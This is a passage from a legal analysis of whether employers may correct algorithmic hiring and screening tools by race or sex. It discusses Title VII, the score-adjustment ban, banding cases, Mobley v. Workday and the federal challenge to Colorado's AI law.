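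*Manhart* is a problem for both examples. Ho and Xiang describe it as a constitutional case, but the Court decided it under Title VII, so it applies to hiring even more directly than they suggest. The hiring model, like the pension plan in *Manhart*, relies on an average. A minority applicant who loved computer science and took every elective would get less credit for those electives than a white applicant with the same transcript. This weakens the possible reply that the pension plan burdened women because of an average, whereas the model corrects a measure that misjudges people.

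Ho and Xiang consider some ways around the problem. They doubt that a court would excuse the use of race because it is only one input among many, since Michigan also counted grades, test scores and essays. Using race only in training looks legally safer, but it discards the information that made the computer science model better. Replacing race with a proxy, such as patterns in people's names, also carries less legal risk on a formal reading of the law, but it encourages people to game the system.

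Ho and Xiang find a more promising basis in cases about government contracts. The best known is *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), in which the Court struck down a rule reserving 30% of the value of city contracts for minority-owned subcontractors. Justice O'Connor wrote that a city could still act against discrimination if it had evidence of it. Ho and Xiang read these cases as allowing explicit, numerical uses of race that the university cases forbid, provided that the government can show how much of a disparity it is responsible for and fits the remedy to that amount.

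For an algorithm, this would mean correcting only part of a gap. Suppose a public agency runs the technician screen that passes 20% of men and 12% of women. If the agency could show that 3 of the 8 percentage points came from its own managers underrating women, it could adjust the model to close those 3 points but would have to leave the other 5. If the gap were racial, the same calculation would apply, but the agency would have to meet a stricter standard.

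This approach has the advantage of giving agencies a reason to look for the causes of bias, whereas the university cases discourage them from looking. But it is hard to measure how much of a disparity comes from biased ratings rather than from differences in training, experience and who applies. Doing so takes good records and considerable statistical judgment, and Ho and Xiang say that the research is not yet advanced enough. An agency with no history of discrimination could not use the defense, no matter how biased the software it bought.

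Ho and Xiang published their article before *SFFA*, and the cases they chose remain relevant. *SFFA* did away with almost all of the law on racial preferences in admissions, but it kept the exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination.

### The suit against Colorado

In April 2026 the Justice Department made a similar argument against Colorado, which had passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in May 2024. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact, in hiring and other important decisions. It exempted systems that a company used only to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

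The AI company xAI sued to block the law that April. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time it had intervened in a case against state regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the Department said the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity."

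The first claim applies the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about Title VII to a state law, and a court that accepted it would cast doubt on disparate-impact law everywhere. The second claim is narrower. A state that forbids discrimination by software except when the purpose is diversity arguably protects some victims and not others. But the exception removed liability only under Colorado's law, so an employer in Denver that preferred applicants by race would still have been subject to Title VII.

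No court has yet had to choose between these arguments. In late April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request (HR Dive, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the order was not a ruling on the merits and that the state was likely to replace the law anyway. On May 14 the governor signed a new act that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act focuses on documentation, transparency and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence a decision. It drops the old law's impact assessments and risk-management programs, according to a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

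xAI's lawsuit has continued even though Colorado has replaced the law it challenged. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the old law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI must file within 28 days of the state's formal rulemaking. In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) described the case as pending and enforcement as still suspended. The state had not issued its final rules when it held a hearing on October 26. The draft rules kept the January 1 date, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

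The privacy group EPIC suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new act removes so many of the challenged provisions that some or all of the claims may be moot. But in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the law firm McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act too.

### Whether the argument covers sex

*SFFA*, *Callais* and most of the Department's opinion are about race, but *Johnson* was about sex. The argument from Title VII's text covers both, because the statute lists sex in the same sentence as race, and *Manhart* was a sex case. Apart from the narrow exception for jobs in which sex is a genuine qualification, a man who loses an interview to a five-point bonus for women has the same claim as a white applicant who loses one to a bonus for Black applicants.

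The constitutional argument is weaker for sex. When a government distinguishes by sex, courts apply intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, which requires only an important objective and a rule substantially related to it. Intermediate scrutiny is still demanding. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the case that established it, a state let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men. The state lost even though it showed that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women.

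The Office of Legal Counsel does not discuss this difference, but its treatment of age suggests that it matters. Federal law also recognizes disparate-impact claims by older workers, and the Department leaves those claims alone because age is not a suspect class, one that triggers strict scrutiny. Courts review sex classifications more strictly than those based on age but less strictly than those based on race. A law that pushes employers to think about sex might therefore be constitutional even if a law that pushes them to think about race is not. The Department does cite the New York custodians' case as extending *Ricci* to sex, but the Second Circuit was applying Title VII, not deciding the constitutional question.

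An argument about race could still weaken women's claims. Section 703(k) applies one disparate-impact test to every protected class, so if a court reads "business necessity" loosely to avoid a constitutional problem with race, that reading will presumably also apply when a woman sues. The Supreme Court said in *Clark v. Martinez* (2005), an immigration case, that giving the same words a different meaning for each category would be inventing a statute.

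*Johnson* is in a similar position. *SFFA* does not directly control a city's preference for women, so a city has a better constitutional defense for using sex in its screening than for using race. But under Title VII, *Johnson* depends on *Weber*'s reading of the statute, and the Court could hardly abandon that reading for race and keep it for sex.

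## Whether applicants screened by software have an expectation the law protects

A man who thinks a screening tool should have passed him would get a different answer under each of the three views. Kim would point out that nobody promised him a particular model. Bent would count the man's weak claim to the job as one reason a valid affirmative action plan may prefer women. On the strict view, he doesn't need a claim to the job to object, because the employer may not judge him by his sex at all.

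Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "expectation." In *Ricci*, Justice Kennedy used the word both for reliance on an announced test and for every employee's expectation of not being judged by race. Most applicants screened by software have little reliance on an announced test, but they fully share the expectation of not being judged by race.

### What an applicant can rely on

A job posting usually lists requirements but not how much each will count, and many applicants don't know that software will read their files. An applicant may spend an evening matching her résumé to the posting. She spent years on the degree and work history it lists, but not because this employer had promised to count them. Salem and colleagues mention that companies such as Goldman Sachs and Amazon have screened candidates by their SAT scores, even candidates with advanced degrees. People study hard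 for the SAT to get into college, and an employer that stopped using the scores would not break a promise to them.

Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that no single correct model exists, which is a good answer to most claims of reliance on résumé screening. But applicants' expectation of not being judged by race doesn't depend on any ranking, correct or not. To answer that expectation, Kim has to argue that the employer did not judge anyone by race, which is harder to defend for some tools than for others.

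Courts let people sue over the second expectation even if they had little chance of getting the job. In the hiring-software case *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the injury is losing the chance to compete on an equal footing, not losing the job. She relied on the State Department case, in which William Shea could sue although he had never applied for the post he wanted. An applicant who asks a court to stop a discriminatory practice therefore does not have to show that he was qualified, though he may have to show it to get damages.

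This rule determines only who may sue, and Shea was allowed to sue but lost. Reliance can still affect who wins. A firm expectation counts against a plan under *Johnson*, and months of preparation make the injury worse under *Ricci*.

### Before anyone has a score

Suppose a company finishes building a screening tool in January and opens applications in March. Unlike the New Haven firefighters, the applicants have no results to lose when the tool is built, so Kennedy's remarks on design favor the company. If the finished tool doesn't use sex, the company can argue that it judged nobody by sex, so it might never need to rely on *Johnson*. If a court disagreed, the company would need a valid affirmative action plan, and the applicants' weak claims to the job would help show that the plan did not burden men too heavily.

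The early date helps much less if the tool takes sex as an input, and *Johnson* is then the company's main defense.

Suppose a company hires every few months, and few women pass its software screen in the spring, so it retrains the model before the summer round. The summer applicants lose nothing they already had, as with Buffalo's new police exam. Under *Johnson*, the company can treat the retraining as part of an existing plan, as long as the company isn't simply maintaining a balance.

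Promises about later rounds could change this. Some employers tell good candidates they reject that they will keep their files for future openings. If the company had told its 50 best spring candidates that it would fill the summer openings from their list, in order, those candidates would have something like New Haven's two-year promotion list. Reordering the list with a retrained model would take away some of what they had been promised.

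### After the scores are in

The company runs the greatest legal risk if it looks at the shortlist, dislikes the number of women on it, changes the model and scores the same people again. This is close to *Ricci*, and worse in one respect, because New Haven promoted nobody, while this company moves particular people ahead of others. The company would probably need a strong basis in evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit over the first shortlist. It could argue that its applicants, unlike the firefighters, had not prepared for anything, but the Second Circuit rejected a similar argument in the New York custodians' case, where the custodians had no firm claim to the transfers they lost.

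*Johnson* partly answers this question. When James Graebner chose Diane Joyce, he too knew who the candidates were and could have looked up their scores. But by then the agency's rules had made all seven candidates eligible, and its plan was in force. A company could copy that arrangement by having the software pass 150 people and letting recruiters choose 100 of them under an existing plan. If it instead decided to interview the top 100, then reran the model because it disliked who they were, it would depart from its own rule.

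Correcting a plain mistake is different. If the tool had read part-time work as unemployment, the company could fix the error and rescore every applicant, even though more women than men would benefit. A rejected man might ask whether the company would have fixed an error that hurt mostly men. The company would have a better answer if it had a written policy of correcting such errors whenever it found them.

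The company might instead drop a vendor's tool after the scores arrive and have recruiters read every file. This looks more like New Haven's decision, because the company discards everyone's results and prefers nobody. The company is probably safe if *Ricci* protects only people who prepared for an announced test. Kim thinks employers may generally abandon a tool this way. But if *Ricci* protects anyone who loses a result because of race, the company needs a defense if it dropped the tool because of the racial pattern in the scores.

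*Johnson* adds little here because the company isn't preferring anyone under an affirmative action plan. The company's reason for giving up the tool matters most. An employer that finds the vendor never checked whether its scores predict job performance has a reason to drop the tool whatever the racial pattern in the scores.

### Tests people prepare for, and promotions

Applicants' reliance is strongest when an employer announces a test. Suppose a software company tells applicants in April that they will take a coding test in June, names the programming language and says it will interview the top 100 scorers. People practice for weeks. If the company throws out the results in July because too few women did well, it has done much the same thing as New Haven and would need the same strong basis in evidence. An affirmative action plan would also be harder to defend than the one in *Johnson*,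 because the announcement left the company no freedom to pick a lower scorer.

The company could instead announce that the score will be one of several things it considers. Like Paul Johnson, applicants would then have less to rely on, but their right not to be judged by sex would be unchanged.

Games and personality tests are harder to prepare for than coding exams. An applicant may spend half an hour on a game that measures attention or appetite for risk without knowing what a good score would be. So an employer that drops such a test upsets less reliance than one that drops a coding exam, even though applicants took a test in both cases.

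For internal promotions, the employer's rules matter most. If software lists the qualified employees and a manager may choose any of them, the case resembles *Johnson*. But if the employer has told its staff that it will promote in order of score, the employees have a claim much like that of the firefighters in *Ricci*. They may have taken courses or accepted unpopular shifts to raise their scores. They also tend to know one another, so they may soon learn who lost a promotion when the ranking changed.

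### Twelve displaced applicants

Outside applicants usually don't know whom they are competing with, but the software can keep a record of whom it selects. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 interviews and the company's model picks 100 of them. The company then revises the model to narrow a racial gap and runs it on the same 1,000 people. The two shortlists share 88 names, so 12 people lose interviews and 12 others gain them. Only 2.4% of the applicants get a different result, but the company can identify the 12 who lost interviews.

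Those names matter on one of three possible readings of *Ricci* that Primus (2010) sets out in *The Future of Disparate Impact*. On the general reading, any remedy for a disparate impact conflicts with the ban on intentional discrimination, so disparate-impact law would probably not survive. On the institutional reading, courts may order race-conscious remedies, but public employers may not freely adopt them on their own. On the visible-victims reading, New Haven went wrong by disadvantaging particular, visible people who had done nothing wrong.

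Primus observes that the remedies courts usually order in disparate-impact cases avoid creating such victims. For instance, a court might order a company to stop using a biased test. Some future applicants would lose a chance, but no particular person would lose a result. In his view, the firefighters suffered because New Haven acted more aggressively than a court would have. This reading fits the difference between retraining a model for the next round of applicants and rescoring the current round.

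Primus also admits that people on both the left and the right may find the distinction unprincipled. They may object that deciding by race is wrong even when nobody can see who lost, or that if it is permissible, it shouldn't become unlawful because someone found out. He thinks these objections have force, but also that the distinction already exists in constitutional cases and may be wise.

Software makes the objections stronger. The 12 applicants are identifiable, but they aren't visible in the way Frank Ricci was, because none of them knows that an earlier model picked them. If the company deleted the old shortlist, nobody could identify them. A rule that protected only visible victims would reward the company for destroying its records, although the applicants would have lost just as much.

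Primus's later article, *Of Visible Race-Consciousness and Institutional Role*, emphasizes how publicly visible the race-conscious part of a remedy is. He wrote it after the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, and he took that decision as a strong sign that the Court would not adopt the general reading. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion is much closer to that reading, and the Court's recent decisions make his prediction less likely to hold. His emphasis on visibility is also hard to reconcile with calls for employers to be open about their algorithms, because under it a company that published its method for correcting racial bias would take a greater legal risk than one that kept the method private.

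The list of 12 names is also weaker evidence than it seems, because retraining always changes a model somewhat. Suppose the company retrained the old model ten times on different random samples of the same data, making no change for race, and about 8 of the 100 places changed hands each time. Most of the 12 swaps could then have come from retraining alone, and it might be impossible to tell which. If the company had instead kept the old model and added points for one racial group, those points would have caused all 12 people to lose their interviews.

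Salem and colleagues propose a method that makes it harder to identify who loses out. When the evidence can't separate candidates, they would often have the employer choose among them at random. Suppose 24 people are too close to rank and 12 interviews remain. Under the old ranking, the 12 with the highest scores would all have been interviewed. In a lottery each has an even chance, so about six of them will miss out. If the employer decided who was too close to rank without using race, those top 12 have little to complain about under Title VII. If it used wider error ranges for one race, some people entered the lottery because of race, and all of the top 12 lost half their chance of an interview, including those who won the draw.

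Even an applicant known by name to have missed out can lose his case, as Paul Johnson did in the Supreme Court. A list of names helps an applicant prove that a change in the screening affected him, but the company can still argue that race or sex did not cause his rejection or that a valid plan justified it.

### Whether a lost interview is enough

A company might say that the 12 lost very little. If it hires 5 of the 100 people it interviews, an interview gives an applicant a 1 in 20 chance of a job on average, so the 12 together lost about 0.6 of a job.

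The Supreme Court's *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) makes that argument difficult. Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow worked in the Intelligence Division of the St. Louis police from 2008 to 2017. A new commander wanted a man in her place, and the department moved her to a uniformed job supervising patrol officers. She kept her rank and pay but lost her FBI credentials, her take-home car and her regular weekday schedule. The lower courts ruled against her because they did not consider these losses significant.

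All nine justices agreed that the ruling could not stand. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for six of them that an employee who challenges a transfer must show "some harm" to a term or condition of her job, but the harm need not be significant. She reasoned that Title VII forbids treating a person worse because of sex, without requiring that the treatment be significantly worse.

*Muldrow* was about someone who already had a job, but a rejected applicant can rely on a different part of the same sentence in the statute, which forbids an employer to "fail or refuse to hire" a person because of race or sex. Because the company hires only from the people it interviews, screening out the 12 meant refusing to hire them, even though the company could say it refused them only an interview. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion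 to Dismiss* (2024), an earlier ruling in *Mobley*, treats deciding who gets a "foot in the door" for an interview as central to equal access to jobs. A lost interview is therefore very likely enough to support a claim, and the 1 in 20 chance mainly affects how much money a court might award.

Some applicants drop in the ranking but still get an interview. A person whom the revised model moves from 20th place to 60th may have no complaint unless the recruiters see the ranking and give it weight. The 2025 order in *Mobley* suggests that an applicant could belong to the group suing over age if the software rated the applicant's skills as a "low" match for the job and the employer saw the rating, even though the employer was free to ignore it.

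*Muldrow* also makes one part of *Johnson* look dated. Justice Brennan pointed out that Johnson kept his job, salary and seniority, much as the lower courts pointed out that Muldrow kept her rank and pay. Nobody could now use those facts to argue that Johnson suffered no discrimination. But Brennan was asking whether a valid plan burdened men too heavily, and the size of a loss can still matter there. *Muldrow* also doesn't undermine Kim's argument that many design steps treat no one worse because of race, since that argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

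### *Mobley v. Workday*

No court appears to have ruled on a screening tool that uses race or sex to correct bias, although Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) predicted that judges would soon face the question. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports little litigation of any kind over screening tools, perhaps because many applicants don't know when employers use them and such suits are complicated.

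The EEOC's first suit over AI in hiring ended without a ruling on the law. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had set its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled in 2023, according to Mondaq's *A New Storm for Employers May Be Forming in the California Sunshine*. The alleged age cutoffs differed by sex, but their purpose was to exclude older applicants, and nobody defended them as a way to correct bias.

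*Mobley* is the most important pending case. Many large employers use Workday's software to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

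In July 2024 Judge Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims go ahead. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, though he may ask to restore them if new evidence emerges. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday told her that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered.

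Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as HR Dive reports. The judge rejected that argument, and on July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its technology evaluates only job qualifications, not traits such as race.

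*Mobley* can't settle whether an employer may use race or sex to correct a screening tool. Mobley claims that a supposedly neutral tool disadvantages people like him, and Workday does not defend the tool as a race-conscious remedy. If he wins, employers will have more reason to look for bias in their software, but they still won't know which corrections the law allows.

Some of the reasoning would carry over to a suit by a white or male applicant. Judge Lin saw no legal difference between delegating hiring decisions to software and delegating them to a person. She also thought that a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college should be liable, even if the employers didn't know. A vendor that secretly added points to women's scores would presumably be liable too.

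The judge's reason for dismissing the intentional discrimination claims helps employers. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a company does not discriminate intentionally merely because it knows that its practice will hurt one group. A developer who replaces managers' ratings with a better measure of output could rely on that rule even if they know that fewer men will pass, but not if they make the change in order to pass fewer men.

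The 12 displaced applicants would also have trouble proving that they were displaced. On May 29, 2026, the magistrate judge handling evidence in *Mobley* ruled that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday also doesn't have to produce its customers' data on applicants. Under its contracts, the employers own that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But when Mobley's side asked employers for it, some told them to ask Workday.

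## Whether the ban on adjusting test scores reaches algorithms

Section 703(l) of Title VII, the score-adjustment ban, may stop an employer from correcting a screening tool by race or sex, whatever applicants expected. In hiring and promotion, employers may not "adjust" scores on "employment related tests," set separate cutoffs or "otherwise alter" the results by protected class, even for a good business reason. If a screening algorithm is such a test, the ban could block a correction that *Johnson* would otherwise allow.

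### The practice Congress ended in 1991

Congress passed the ban to end race-norming, the practice of scoring people against others of their own race. The main example involved the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve tests of mental, perceptual and manual skills. According to *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, it was the country's most widely used employment test by the late 1980s. The Labor Department had evidence that the battery could help select workers for all 12,000 jobs in the U.S. economy, and set up a system that used the results to refer job seekers to employers.

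Referring applicants by raw score would have produced large racial gaps and probably led to disparate-impact claims. The department therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group. A raw score of 300 might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd. According to a House minority report quoted in the Wisconsin Attorney General's *OAG 18-92* (1992), the three groups were Black, Hispanic and everyone else, and employers received the converted score.

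A National Academies committee recommended that score adjustments, possibly including these percentiles, continue to play some role, but Congress prohibited race-norming in a compromise civil rights bill that became law in 1991. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed an earlier version in 1990 because he thought it would lead employers to hire by quota, and some people believed that it required race-norming.

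The Labor Department's conversion was a standing formula, set before the department saw any particular results. A developer who writes a race-based formula before anyone applies therefore can't rely on timing alone to avoid the ban, though timing helps a great deal under *Ricci*.

The ban also covers adjustments that make a test more accurate. Bent imagines a city whose fire department exam has a written part and a field test. The written part predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, and the field test does the opposite. The city could improve its predictions by counting the written part for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of anyone else's, but this would be illegal.

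An affirmative action plan may not exempt an employer from the ban either. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), white men sued the city after it rejected them for firefighter jobs. Bent reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that separating exam scores by race and sex amounted to using different cutoffs, and that even a valid plan must comply with the ban.

Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), another appeals court accepted a test that required thirty push-ups of men and fourteen of women, because the sexes differ physically and the two requirements were equally demanding. That reasoning would not justify a lower cutoff for women on a coding test.

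### Is a screening algorithm a test?

Congress did not define "employment related tests." Bent, who wants employers with valid affirmative action plans to be able to use race-aware algorithms, argues that algorithms are not tests. He points out that Congress used the broader term "employment practice" in the same 1991 act, in its disparate impact provision. The federal disability law refers to "qualification standards, employment tests or other selection criteria," which suggests that tests are only one way of selecting people. Bent also found that the 1991 debates were about aptitude tests, with no hint that the ban would cover other ways of choosing candidates.

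He gives the example of an employer that has a valid plan and interviews white applicants with a high school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. He thinks the ban doesn't apply, because a grade average is a hiring criterion and not a test. He takes the same view of an algorithm that predicts performance from facts about an applicant.

The Wisconsin Attorney General also read the word narrowly. A state agency with a vacancy normally received the names of the people with the top 5 to 10 scores on a civil service exam. If it had an approved affirmative action plan, it could ask for up to three more names of people who had passed and who belonged to particular racial or ethnic groups or were of one sex. The attorney general concluded that adding these names was a selection procedure, not a test, and left everyone's score unchanged.

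But other parts of this opinion support a broader reading. The attorney general relied on a dictionary that defines a test as "a technique for measuring objectively an individual's personal characteristics, potentialities, or accomplishments." That fairly describes what many screening tools are supposed to do. He also thought that interviews could count as tests when they measure candidates' relative qualifications. If so, software that scores a recorded interview can surely count too. An earlier House bill also used the phrase "written employment test," while the final law does not mention writing.

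Congress's intent in 1991 may also matter less to today's Supreme Court than to Bent. In *Bostock*, the Court held that Title VII protects gay and transgender workers, although few members of Congress would have expected this in 1964.

If a rejected applicant cites the ban and the employer replies that its software isn't a test, the employer can hardly also claim section 703(h)'s protection for ability tests. It could argue instead that the test isn't "employment related," but it would then struggle to show that the test was job related if someone brought a disparate-impact claim.

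Whether the ban reaches an algorithm probably depends on the tool. Applicants complete questionnaires, games and scored video interviews to be assessed, so Bent's argument is weak for these. It is stronger for software that ranks résumés, because applicants don't perform any task for the employer. But this software may give each applicant a score, and no court seems to have decided whether the ban applies. Even if it doesn't, an employer that adjusts those scores by race must still answer a claim of disparate treatment.

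### Changing the formula after the results

New Haven's fire exams were plainly tests, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not have to define "test" in *Ricci*. Justice Kennedy cited the ban in arguing against two of the city's proposed alternatives. He wrote that changing the weights to 30 percent for the written exam and 70 percent for the oral exam "could well have violated" the ban.

The other alternative was banding, which meant rounding scores to the nearest whole number and treating candidates with the same number as tied. New Haven used to do this, but a state court ruled that the city's charter did not allow it. The city argued that banding would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the vacant posts. Kennedy wrote that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores appear higher, "would have violated" the ban on adjusting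 test scores.

Both changes would have applied the same formula to every candidate. That may not be enough, because a court may also ask why the employer changed the formula. Kennedy was less certain about the weights than about banding, but he did not explain why. Perhaps he thought a city could have reasons unrelated to race for giving more weight to an oral exam. He was discussing an exam that people had already taken, and his remarks on designing a fair test suggest that an employer has more freedom to choose the weights before anyone takes the test.

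San Francisco had lost a similar case before the ban existed. According to *San Francisco Police Officers v. City and County of San Francisco* (N.D. Cal. 1985), the city set the weights for the three parts of its police promotion exams in September 1983. The results it reported in February 1984 showed that minority candidates had done much worse, and the city then changed the weights. A law journal comment, *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been*, describes the Ninth Circuit's 1987 ruling that this rescoring violated Title VII. The court later withdrew that opinion but reached the same conclusion in its replacement.

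A developer would do much the same by changing the weights a model gives to experience and education until more women appeared on a finished shortlist. The new weights would apply to every applicant, but a man who lost his place could argue that the employer had altered the results because of sex.

### The banding cases

Salem and colleagues cite decisions on banding to support their error ranges. The earliest of the four main cases is *Kirkland v. New York State Department of Correctional Services*, which Lumbard (1983) decided for the Second Circuit. In 1981, 739 people took an exam for promotion to prison lieutenant. Minority candidates passed at nearly the same rate as others (88% compared with 92%), but most ranked low on the promotion list. They made up 22.9% of the candidates but received 21 of the first 225 promotions (9.3%).

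Under a settlement, the state sorted everyone who had passed the exam into three zones and treated people in the same zone as equally fit. According to Salem and colleagues, the state based the zones on the exam's estimated measurement error. It ranked people within each zone at random, but offered posts first to minority candidates in the top remaining zone, until minority candidates had received 21% of all promotions.

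Lumbard approved the settlement, writing that the other officers had no "legally protected interest in the mere expectation of appointments" under a presumptively discriminatory system. Justice Ginsburg made a similar argument about expectations in her *Ricci* dissent. *Kirkland* also predates the score-adjustment ban by eight years. New York would probably lose today under Kennedy's reasoning in *Ricci*, because it created the zones after seeing the racial results.

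San Francisco tried banding after its reweighting plan failed. It gave new police exams in 1989, and minority candidates again did worse. The city then calculated each exam's standard error of measurement, which estimates how much a person's score would vary by chance if he took the exam repeatedly:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability measures how consistent an exam's scores are, with 1 meaning perfectly consistent. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the reliability is 0.96, the standard error is 2 points. San Francisco multiplied its standard errors by 1.96, the usual figure for 95% confidence, and got bands of 4 points for sergeants and 5.48 points for assistant inspectors. Each band began at the highest remaining score and slid down as the city promoted the top scorers.

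The trial court rejected the city's first proposal, which was to choose within each band by race alone, but approved the plan after the city added professional conduct, education, and training and experience as criteria. The Ninth Circuit upheld this version in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (Wallace, 1992). The police union argued that the plan violated the new ban, but the Ninth Circuit did not consider the argument because the union raised it only in its reply brief.

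Wallace read the 1991 act's exception for lawful affirmative action as protecting plans that were lawful before the act. Because the ban was part of the same act, an employer could still argue that the ban doesn't apply to a plan that satisfies *Johnson*. But the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Dean* supports the opposite conclusion, and that court was actually deciding a claim under the ban.

*Boston Police Superior Officers Federation v. City of Boston* (Campbell, 1998) arose when Boston's police department promoted twenty sergeants to lieutenant. The nineteen top scorers included two Black officers. The department gave the twentieth post to Rafael Ruiz, a Black officer who had scored 88, and three white officers who had scored 89 sued. In strict rank order, the department would have promoted 20% of the eligible white officers and 12.5% of the eligible Black officers. Promoting Ruiz brought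 both rates to almost 19%.

The First Circuit upheld the promotion as a narrow remedy for the department's past discrimination. The white officers had sued under the equal protection clause, so the score-adjustment ban was not at issue.

The Seventh Circuit was the first appeals court to decide whether banding violates the ban, in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*. Posner (2001) noted that earlier decisions upholding banding, including ones from San Francisco and Boston, had not considered the question. Chicago had banded scores on its fire department's promotion exams. If 92 and 93 fell into the same band, a Black candidate with 92 counted as equal to a white candidate with 93.

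Posner wrote that adding 10 points to every Black candidate's score would be race-norming, but that banding is not race-norming in itself. Schools band scores when they replace numbers with letter grades. A student with 90 benefits from getting the same A as a student with 100, while a student with 89 is hurt by getting the same B as one with 80. Banding removes distinctions that may mean little and isn't likely to favor one group. But Posner thought it would be forbidden if an employer adopted it "to make lower black scores seem higher." Kennedy quoted this passage in *Ricci*.

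An employer that wants to use banding today should therefore choose the bands for measurement reasons, before it has results, and use the same width for everyone. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the courts approved banding only in this limited sense.

### Ranking people only when the evidence allows it

Salem and colleagues propose a more flexible method than sorting candidates into bands. In their example, three candidates score 82, 68 and 67, and the employer can interview two of them. Each score is accurate to within 3 points, so the candidates' real abilities lie between 79 and 85, between 65 and 71, and between 64 and 70. The first candidate is clearly the best, because her whole range is above the other two. The other two ranges overlap, so the employer can't be confident that the candidate with 68 is better than the one with 67. An ordinary ranking would choose the candidate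 with 68 every time. Under this method, the employer can interview the first candidate and choose between the other two at random.

One candidate ranks above another only if the gap between their scores is larger than the sum of their margins of error. With margins of 3 points each, the gap must be more than 6 points. The result is a partially ordered set, in which some pairs of candidates are not ranked against each other.

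This method can represent rankings that fixed bands can't. Suppose three people score 74, 69 and 64, again with margins of 3. The employer can't rank the middle person against either of the others, but it can rank the 74 above the 64. With fixed bands, the employer would have to group the middle person with one of the others, treat all three as equal, or treat all three as different.

If everyone has the same margin, race plays no part in the ranking. The main objection is then that the ranking is less accurate, because a person who scores 68 is still slightly more likely to be better than one who scores 67. San Francisco's police union made this argument against banding. Wallace accepted the trial court's finding that considering other qualifications within a band could lead to better choices. A lottery adds no such information, so the employer gives up a little accuracy to give the lower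 scorer a fair chance when the evidence is weak.

### A wider range for one group

The legal difficulty begins when the margin depends on race or sex. Suppose one interview remains, and a woman has scored 74 and a man 67. If both margins are 3 points, her range runs from 71 to 77 and his from 64 to 70, so she ranks above him and gets the interview.

Now suppose the man belongs to a racial group with few members in the training data, and the developer gives everyone in that group a margin of 6 points. His range becomes 61 to 73, which overlaps hers, so the employer has to choose between them at random. His chance of an interview rises from zero to one half, and hers falls from certainty to one half. If he had belonged to a different racial group, she would have gotten the interview.

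Salem and colleagues could reply that nobody has adjusted a score, since his is still 67 and hers is still 74. They distinguish their method from normalizing scores, which gives each group a similar distribution of scores before ranking everyone together. The Wisconsin Attorney General also thought Congress wanted to stop employers from changing scores, not necessarily to control how they use accurately reported ones.

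A wider margin can also hurt the person who receives it. If the man had scored 74 and the woman 67, he would have ranked above her with a margin of 3 points, but not with a margin of 6. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious hiring committee may also see wide ranges as a reason to reject people.

These replies are probably not enough if the tool is a test. The ban also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" by race, and the result that matters here is whether the woman outranks the man. The method works much like separate cutoffs. To avoid ranking below the woman with 74, a candidate with a margin of 3 needs at least 68 points, while one with a margin of 6 needs only 65.

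The wider margin harms some members of the group, but this is a weak defense because race determines who gets the wider margin. Letter grades also help some students and hurt others, but they do so according to the students' scores. Even if the margins are statistically correct, that is not a defense, since the separate exam weights in Bent's example could be statistically correct too.

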